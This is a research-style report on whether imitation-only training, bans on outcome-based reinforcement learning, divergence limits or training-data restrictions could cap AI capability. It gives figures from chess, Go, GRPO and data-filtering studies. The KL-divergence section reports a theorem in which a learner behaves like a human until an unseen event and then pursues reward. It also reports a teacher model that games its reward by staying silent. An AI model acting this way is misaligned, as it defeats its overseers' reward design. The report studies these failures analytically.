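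To study averaging, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a fixed share of correct facts and random errors on the rest. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, a small GPT-2 model trained on their paragraphs got more than 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. The temperature 0 model's margin over its experts was much larger than in chess, but the experiment was designed so that the experts erred independently. Their wrong answers were therefore scattered over many options, while their right answers coincided. Real experts who went to the same schools and read the same textbooks are likely to share more of their mistakes.

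Choosing the best source can work even when most people share a misconception, provided that people write mainly about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. Suppose each wrote nine-tenths of the text on their own field and one-tenth of the text on the other's. On a test divided equally between the fields, each scores 60%. A model that reproduces the mixture of their answers scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, without any change of temperature. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two sources, this kind of gain is possible only if, averaged over the test questions, the source who does better on a question is also more likely to have written about it.

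In one experiment, a model that learned from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts reached nearly perfect accuracy, as long as there were many experts and they mostly kept to their specialities. Pooling specialists' knowledge in this way probably contributes most to the breadth of ordinary language models. It gives a user the best available specialist's answer in every field, but not a better one.

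Combining knowledge is more worrying for anyone who wants a cap, because it produces answers that no source had. For example, one expert may know who a woman's husband is and another may know where that man was born, but neither can say where the woman's husband was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on such facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which a single expert knew both steps. The model learned almost all the individual facts. It correctly answered 34% of two-step questions that crossed from one expert's field to another's, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

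Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into one of choosing sources, since the model can look up one expert's fact and then the other's. A model with a billion weights is small by current standards, but their preliminary runs suggested that a larger one would help only a little. Their framework does not cover discovering skills that no source had in any form.

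### Imitators of strong players

Older work on games has imitated skilled players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's paper introduced Maia, a family of nine chess networks built to play like people at particular ratings. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating range, from the 1100s to the 1900s. Maia plays the move it predicts a person at that level would be most likely to make, without searching ahead. Each of the five versions in the paper's main comparison reached a peak accuracy of 51% to 53% in predicting people's moves. No version of Stockfish, or of the self-taught engine Leela, did better than 46%.

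Maia always plays the move it predicts is likeliest, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, so it should outplay weak sources as ChessFormer does. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version does play above the rating range it learned from. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. Lichess rates Maia 1100 between 1520 and 1576, depending on the speed of the game. That is roughly 400 points above its sources, though a bot's rating depends somewhat on who chooses to play it.

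Imitators of stronger players, however, seem to play worse than the people they copied. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the Maia bots' ratings rose much less from one version to the next than the ratings of the players they copied. They put Maia 1900 hundreds of points below its sources, except in very fast games, in which people have little time to calculate. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson and colleagues' statement about every version, but the two teams agree about the weaker versions.

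| Model | Ratings of the people it copied | Its strength compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | Up to 1000 | 450 to 500 points above the ceiling |
| Maia 1100 | 1100 to 1199 | Roughly 400 points above |
| ChessFormer 1300 | Up to 1300 | About 200 points above the ceiling |
| ChessFormer 1500 | Up to 1500 | Not above the ceiling |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 to 1999 | Hundreds of points below, according to Jacob and colleagues |

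Imitators have a similar record in Go. Jacob and colleagues report that programs trained only to imitate human play had not got past a middling expert level on Go servers, even though they learned from the games of top experts and masters.

The likely reason is that strong players plan. A person may spend a minute calculating the consequences of a move, while a network that answers in a single pass has to predict the result without doing the calculation. Jacob and colleagues tested this by adding a short search to the Maia networks. The search tried 50 continuations per move, guided by the network's probabilities and its estimate of who was winning. At the best settings, it improved predictions of 1100-rated players by only 0.2 percentage points but of 1900-rated players by 1.1, as expected if better players look further ahead. Search also made the models much stronger. Some versions won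 more than 90% of their games against the same network without search, while also predicting human moves better than that network did.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues' result probably differs because their search kept closer to the moves the network predicts a human would make, since their predictions also got worse when they loosened that constraint.

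*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea to reach much higher ratings. Its program, Allie, learned from 91 million human games to predict moves, thinking times and winners. Allie searches longer in positions where it expects a person to think longer. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people, its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. It played at about the same level as its opponents rated 2500, who are better than 99.6% of Lichess players.

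Allie learned everything from people and searches only at inference, so an imitation-only rule would probably permit it. Its designers wanted an even match and had it search only about 50 continuations per move. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the same network could surpass the people it learned from if it searched much longer.

The best-known comparison between copying people and learning from results is in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's paper on the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict moves from a collection of amateur games. The other started from random play and learned only from games against itself, using the winner of each game and a search that improved on the network's own choices. After three days of training, the network trained on human games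 predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught one. It had also played better at the start, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

In Silver and colleagues' comparison, the network that copied people more accurately played worse, so accuracy in copying is a poor measure of strength. Silver and colleagues say that expert data may impose a ceiling on a system's performance, and people often cite the comparison as proof that it does, but the comparison does not tell us whether the human-trained player had surpassed the amateurs it learned from. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) had already trained a network that predicted experts' moves in 55% of positions, as accurately as a human player ranked 6 dan, a high rank. That accuracy does not mean the network played as well as a 6-dan player, and Jacob and colleagues' account of later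 imitators suggests that the difference was large.

### Guessing the next word

Language models have most clearly surpassed people at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in passages of web text. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice barely helped, as the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, over about five hours, stayed between 26% and 32% accuracy.

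Shlegeris and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50 people predicted a podcast transcript. The group's accuracy was 28%, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

Part of the gap arises because people have no experience of guessing fragments of words, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. A count of correct guesses also ignores the probabilities that prediction loss depends on. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked 54 people to judge how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and used 1,640 of these judgements to estimate a typical person's prediction loss. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. This estimate is less reliable than the accuracy figures, because it heavily penalises badly stated odds and some participants found the scoring confusing.

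These experiments support the argument that predicting text can take more skill than writing it, but they reveal little about a model's other abilities. GPT-2 was better than people at guessing tokens but much worse at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may out-predict people because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

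### The size of the excess and its conditions

In real games, imitators without search have beaten their sources by 200 to 500 rating points when the sources were weak, and have matched them or fallen short when the sources were stronger. None of these models outplayed the best human players by imitation alone. The margin was far larger in Abreu and colleagues' invented world, where the experts' errors were independent or their specialities were well separated. How much of that margin would carry over to medicine or programming depends on how often practitioners make the same mistakes and how much of what they write falls outside their competence.

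This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who wants to keep models at the level of skilled people. Correcting the slips of mediocre players moves a model towards that level, but not necessarily past it, and the gains shrink as the players being copied get better. However, this applies mainly to a network that answers in one pass. In these experiments, adjusting the temperature, writing out reasoning and adding search all raised performance without any change to the training data, and an imitation-only rule would still let whoever runs the model use all three.

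## Would a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning hold capability down?

A ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning would remove only the stage of training in which a model learns from whether a checker marks its answers correct. The ban would hold capability down if that stage teaches models to do new things. But if it mostly makes models reliable at things they could already do occasionally, anyone willing to run a model many times could get much of the benefit without that training.

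### One update, step by step

Much of the research uses a version of the method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight or sixteen. The training program compares each attempt's score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.43. Dividing by it turns the +0.75 for each success into +1.73 and the −0.25 for each failure into −0.58. The program raises or lowers the probability of each token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's result, usually with a limit on how much one update can change it. The updated model then writes the next group of attempts.

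The program rewards every step in a successful attempt, including the useless ones, because it cannot identify which step made the attempt succeed. The comparison within the group corrects for much of this. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that a step tends to become more probable if it is more common among the successes than among the failures on the same problem. A step that is equally common in both gets equal pushes up and down.

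If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in about 15% of groups of eight, while a model with a one-in-a-million chance would need about 125,000 groups, on average, to succeed once.

### Pass@k and the cost of a ban

Researchers measure what a model can do occasionally with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

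pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that is right 2% of the time has about a 99.4% chance of being right at least once in 256 independent tries (1 − 0.98^256).

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@256 | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 2% | 99.4% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 23% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

Anyone with an answer checker can run the model until the checker accepts an answer. At a 2% success rate, this takes 50 attempts on average. If reinforcement learning would have raised the rate to 50%, the average would have been two. On such a problem, the ban multiplies the average number of attempts by 25 but does not prevent a solution, so it moves computation from training to use.

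Training also takes computation, so a ban can save money for someone with few problems to solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on a standard collection of about 7,500 mathematics problems. The model went through the collection 20 times, making eight attempts at each problem each time, for a total of 1.2 million attempts. If training saves 48 attempts per problem afterwards, it takes 25,000 problems to make up for those used in training, leaving aside the computation needed to update the weights. A company with millions of customers would pass that point quickly, but a group that wanted 50 hard problems solved would do better not to train. A ban would therefore burden ordinary commercial use more than a small project with one dangerous aim, which is close to the opposite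 of what a regulator would want.

### The same models before and after training

This reasoning depends on the untrained model having a low but not negligible success rate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this is usually true by comparing models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights and came from several families. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but when every model was given more attempts, the untrained ones always caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

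Yue and colleagues also tracked one model during training. Its success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell. They argue that training makes the model produce its most likely solutions even more often, and rarer ones that would have solved other problems less often. When they measured the probability of the trained model's answers under the base model, the answers looked like ones the base model was already likely to write.

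With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had answered correctly in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

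Some smaller studies from 2026 had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems were not very hard for it, since it got them right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a trained 14-billion-weight model scored 2.1 percentage points higher than its base model with one attempt and about 4.8 points higher with four to sixteen, but lower with 64.

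The main claim on the other side came from ProRL, a 2025 recipe by Liu and colleagues for much longer reinforcement learning. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise it, ProRL's developers argued that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, a team that includes several of ProRL's developers, later tested its models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), with up to 16,384 attempts at each question. The later of two ProRL models solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

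Luck accounts for part of the 48 and the 175. A question with a one-in-8,192 chance of success per attempt will be solved in only about 63% of tests with 8,192 attempts. But a few kinds of puzzle showed a lasting gain, including one version of graph colouring, in which the model colours linked points so that no two neighbours match. On another hard version, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. Someone who saw only the single-attempt scores would probably have concluded that training had created a new ability.

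ProRL's developers also started from a small model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, rather than from a base model in the strict sense. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through large-scale outcome-based reinforcement learning. The tests by Wu and colleagues therefore measure what a further round of reinforcement learning adds, and may understate what a ban on all such training would remove. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's outputs, unlike reinforcement learning, extends the range of problems a model can solve. Most of their mathematics comparisons avoid this problem because they start from models trained only to predict text.

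### Getting the gains by sampling alone

Repeated attempts at a problem help only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Karan and Du (*Reasoning with Sampling*, 2025) asked how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a user can recover in a single answer, without further training or an answer checker. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely answers even more likely, a sampling program should be able to do the same directly.

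Lowering the temperature is a crude way to do this, because it favours likely tokens one at a time without regard to where they lead. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the opening steps, so it favours the second step by 0.36 to 0.16. Karan and Du instead raise the probability of each whole solution to a power. Squaring these probabilities gives the first step a weight of 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the program favours the first step, which leads to the single most likely solution.

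No program can calculate this for every possible answer, so theirs approximates it. It writes a draft, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the one the model assigns a higher probability. In their experiments, the program did this ten times for every 192 tokens of text and raised the model's probabilities to the fourth power. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion weights, it recovered most of the benefit of GRPO.

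| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Short programming tasks | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Advanced science questions | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, which GRPO was trained on, low temperature alone gave about two-thirds of GRPO's gain and the new method gave 87%. The new method beat GRPO on programming, which is less surprising because the GRPO training did not include programming. Karan and Du report still larger leads for the model Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO was a weak baseline there because it barely improved mathematics and made programming worse.

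The method produces nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, which is a modest amount of extra computation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports later work finding that generating several answers and choosing the best recovers most of the method's gains. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour mainly at a few points where the model was undecided, and that substituting the trained model's choices at those points recovers most of the trained model's accuracy. At least on tests like these, much of what a ban would withhold therefore seems to be a small number of better decisions per answer.

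A ban might also lead developers to train larger base models, to make up for the usefulness they could no longer add through reinforcement learning. Someone who obtained one of these models and ignored the ban would then start from a stronger position than if the developer had trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning.

### When training does find something new

A fall in pass@256 does not prove that training added nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the effort in ordinary training goes to problems that cannot raise this number. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost certain. Further training on that problem can only make the model more reliable on it, and it narrows the range of solutions the model tries on other problems. In one of their runs, the last three-quarters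 of training raised the single-attempt score on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. Standard GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, so this method needs a version that penalises failures even without a success to compare them with. A developer who wanted new abilities could therefore choose a form of training better suited to finding them than the forms most of these studies tested.

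Abdulsalam and colleagues have perhaps the clearest evidence of a new ability, because they controlled everything the model saw beforehand. They trained a small network from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and was rewarded only for ending on the right letter. On 40% of the training problems, a solution that used only the original rules needed more than 256 tokens. After thousands of updates, the network began to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". The earlier training data contained no merged steps.

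On the two hardest groups of problems, the untrained network never succeeded in 1,024 attempts, while the trained one solved them reliably within 16. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on simplifying logical circuits. The starting model rarely solved the problems too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved, within 16 attempts, 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

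These are real discoveries, though the token limit made them necessary. The starting language model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so a developer under a ban might have solved many of the others by allowing longer answers. That would probably have worked less well for the small network, which solved only 62.5% of the easiest problems in 1,024 attempts even though their solutions fitted within the limit.

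Whether training finds a new behaviour may depend on how often that behaviour turns up by chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that had to learn to change course after their own failures. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action, which is the number of groups multiplied by the chance that a group contains such a success. Training strengthened the old habit when this number was below a threshold, but above it the model learned the new action and applied it across different rules. With groups of eight and a one-in-a-million action, 100,000 groups should yield about 0.8 successful groups, and ten million should yield about 80. A laboratory with a hundred times a university team's computing power can therefore discover behaviour that the team would report as unreachable. The study covers one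 kind of behaviour in an artificial world, and its fitted formula did not predict results for new model sizes.

A developer can also raise a model's odds of solving hard problems by starting with easier ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stops making progress near the limit of the base model's ability because the model gets no successes to learn from on the problems that most need new reasoning. If the model first becomes good at slightly easier problems, its success rate on the next level may rise from negligible to low, and training can continue.

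Some researchers have looked inside models for signs of new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable at the start of reinforcement learning and clear by the end. The paper concludes that training built these features from scratch. This shows that training changed how the model works, but a model with new features could still solve only problems that it had solved one time in a thousand before training.

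*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes them to the whole system, in which rewards combine with search, interaction or new information. If this is right, a ban would remove one component and leave the others legal. A survey from the same year, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute "fundamental and unresolved". Most of the evidence fits a view in between, that training reliably strengthens abilities a model already has and sometimes combines them into ones it almost never showed before. The largest models in these before-and-after comparisons have 32 billion weights, so the results are a poor guide to how much new ability leading developers' far larger training runs produce.

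### Long tasks and missing checkers

On long tasks, making a model more reliable is almost the same as giving it a new ability. If a task takes n steps and the model gets each step right with probability q, the whole attempt succeeds with probability q^n. At 90% per step, a model completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Training that improves an already good success rate on each step can therefore let a model complete tasks it almost never could before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving small steps the model can already manage until it can complete long chains of them.

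Repeated sampling cannot easily make up this difference. At one success in 38,000 attempts, even 256 attempts give less than a 1% chance of completing the task. If a checker can mark each step, however, the user can retry only the failed steps and finish all 100 in about 111 tries on average. Proof checkers allow something like this because they verify a proof line by line. But someone running a business or a long laboratory project usually learns only much later whether an early decision was right.

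A user with no checker has to choose among the answers another way, often by taking the most frequent one, which fails if the model gives the right answer 2% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. An unreliable checker becomes less useful as right answers get rarer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 2% of the time, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1% of them are. In many practical tasks the user cannot retry at all, because an attempt does something irreversible, such as sending an email or spending a budget.

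A ban would therefore hold capability down most where an AI has to act over many steps with little feedback. Cohen and colleagues' proposal to forbid long-term planning agents targets the same kind of system. But the studies above mostly test problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues say that the limit they found may partly reflect a lack of repeated interaction with an environment, and that such interaction could let a model produce experience unlike anything in its original data. If so, reinforcement learning on long tasks may add more capability than their experiments suggest, and a ban would remove more of it.

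A ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning would not cap capability at human level. It would not prevent superhuman performance on short problems with a good checker, such as finding a flaw in a program when a test can confirm it. On long tasks, the limit depends on the base model's reliability at each step, which developers can raise without reinforcement learning by using more data and larger networks.

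### Allowing reinforcement learning close to an imitator

A softer rule might permit reinforcement learning as long as the trained model stays statistically close to an imitator of people. Developers already use a penalty of this kind to keep training stable, so the rule would have the advantage of familiarity. The usual measure is the divergence of the trained model π from the imitator β:

KL(π‖β) = average of ln[π(output) ÷ β(output)] over outputs sampled from π

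Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A trained model has infinite divergence from the imitator if it sometimes produces an output the imitator would never produce.

A limit on divergence from an imitator still allows training to make rare outputs much more common. Suppose the imitator solves a problem with probability p, and training produces a model that gives only the correct solutions, in the same proportions as before. Each correct solution is then 1/p times as probable, so the divergence is ln(1/p). Going from 2% to complete reliability takes only 3.9 nats for the whole answer. A limit of ten nats would let a developer turn a success rate of one in 22,000 into certainty, and even a limit of one nat would allow an increase from 2% to about 43%. Real training diverges more than this ideal for the same gain, but the calculation shows that a model can stay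 close to an imitator and become far more capable than the imitator normally appears. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty for divergence left the single-attempt gains from training roughly unchanged, though it lowered pass@128 considerably.

A further difficulty is that an imitator always only approximates a person. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator's uncertainty about this leads it to give the action a probability of 0.5%. A trained model that takes the action 0.5% of the time matches the imitator perfectly, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Cohen and colleagues show that a capable reinforcement learner can exploit this uncertainty.

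Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like the person until a particular event occurs, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, the data cannot rule this program out. If the program is 20 bits longer than one that simply describes the person, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. A reinforcement learner can therefore wait for the event and then adopt the reward-seeking behaviour, which adds about 20 bits of divergence in total, however long the behaviour continues.

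More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also show that limiting the learner by another common measure, total variation distance, would be worse, because the learner would raise the probability only of actions that are best for its reward, even if the imitator copies the person perfectly.

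Their experiment shows part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral served as the imitator, and the team trained a copy of it to play a teacher in a written conversation. The teacher earned a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The team limited the copy's divergence from the original to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which the teacher could collect over and over. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after several silent turns Mixtral itself is likely to produce more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

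Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. The trained model was therefore probably further from real people than from the model of people. When another language model compared the conversations, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time. The experiment produced bad teaching rather than superhuman ability, and the team says its models were too weak to test the full theory. But it shows that behaviour can change completely even when the divergence per token is small. A rule would have to limit the total divergence over a whole task, and even a limit of 10 nats was not strict enough here.

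The rule would also have to specify a fixed imitator to compare the trained model with. ProRL penalised divergence too, but periodically reset the reference model during training. If each reset uses the latest version of the trained model, the final model can end up far from the first even though each stage stays close to the one before.

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix the method with a more cautious imitator. It gives each action at most the lowest probability that any of its leading explanations of the person would give, and it requests human help where those explanations disagree. Under the theory's assumptions, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real person. No one yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues say one would offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", which is more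 than a human-level cap allows.

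## Can restricting the training data cap what a model learns?

A restricted-corpus rule could require developers to leave a subject out of the training data, use only text that people wrote, or use only text from before a certain date. Researchers have mostly tested the first option.

### Leaving out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that knew little about certain hazardous topics in biology but were otherwise normal. Their filter starts with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to a summary by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the work. A program searched more than 400 million documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked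 the documents flagged in the final stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter. They compared the models on a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but close to the hazardous topics. A model could beat chance on the original test without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% and random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the answers.

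The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models the team had altered after training to suppress the subject. Filtering did not reduce overall performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the suppressed models could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount used in the models' original training, is not a large amount. They think good text on the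 subject would be harder to get than the computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an individual could afford the computing.

The filter also made little difference when the missing material was in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the removed field. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well when given the relevant abstract. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and reason from it. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, so a rule restricting a subject would also have to cover what the model can read after training. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage for companies that run their own models, because those companies could give trusted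 users a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

### Later filtering studies

Anthropic has published a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about weapons of mass destruction from the training data of a medium-sized model. Its score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtering cut the model's score above chance by about a third. Scores on other subjects did not fall significantly.

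Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also had trouble defining what to remove. They tested several classifiers on documents that a language model had written as clear examples of harmful and harmless text. A large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful did best. But when they added a classifier with written instructions as a second check on real training data, the filtered model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suggest that real documents differ from the model-written ones and that harm is hard to specify in instructions. A statute that describes a forbidden subject in words would probably face the same problem.

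Removing every document about a subject can still leave some of that subject in the training data, because documents about other subjects often contain a few sentences on it. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford replaced medical words with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this harmed its ability to predict medical text as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.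 Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for a rule aimed at large models. But Llama 3.1 405B has over 200 times as many weights as the largest model in that study, and filtered models can keep improving even as the gap widens. Maiwald and colleagues filtered one broad group of proteins out of the training data for models of protein sequences, and their gap also widened with size. Yet on one prediction task for the missing group, making the filtered model larger brought roughly a third of the improvement it brought the unfiltered model, though the estimate is very uncertain. The filtered model was apparently learning some of the missing subject from related data. A modest amount of further training on the missing proteins restored the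 lost performance.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that very little further training can undo a filter's effect. A model with about a billion weights, trained without medical documents, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is far less text than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because predicting a kind of text depends partly on style, which a model can learn faster than the answers to exam questions.

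Glarou and Jaggi added occasional training steps that made medical text less probable, and closing the gap then took about 20 times the resources. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers what a model learns about a subject into a designated part of the network, which developers can then remove. The paper reports better results than filtering when some documents are mislabeled. Both methods need the forbidden text during training, so a law that banned it from the corpus would rule out two of the more promising ways to achieve the law's purpose.

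Developers may also become less willing to discard text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that quality filters help small models, but that training on all available text may work better as computing power grows. Although the paper did not test filtering by subject, a company short of data would dislike any rule that shrinks its corpus.

### Admitting only text that people wrote

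An imitation-only rule needs a corpus of human text, because text from a language model may pass on skills that the model acquired through reinforcement learning. Developers could once assume that humans had written most of the web. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports that a detection model found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of web pages. The share has been rising since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Many pages in the sample predate that release, and among those published after it the share was 35%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

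Other estimates are similar or higher. A preprint from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive estimated that 35 percent of new websites use AI-written text (reported in AI Directory's *Study estimates 35 percent new websites use AI written text*). The research firm Graphite counted only articles and lists, and judged about half of the new ones to be mainly AI-generated (reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

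| Estimate | What it counted | Share with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All web pages, sampled in July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Imperial, Stanford and the Internet Archive | New websites, 2022 to 2025 | About 35%, wholly or partly |
| Graphite | New English-language articles since early 2025 | About half |

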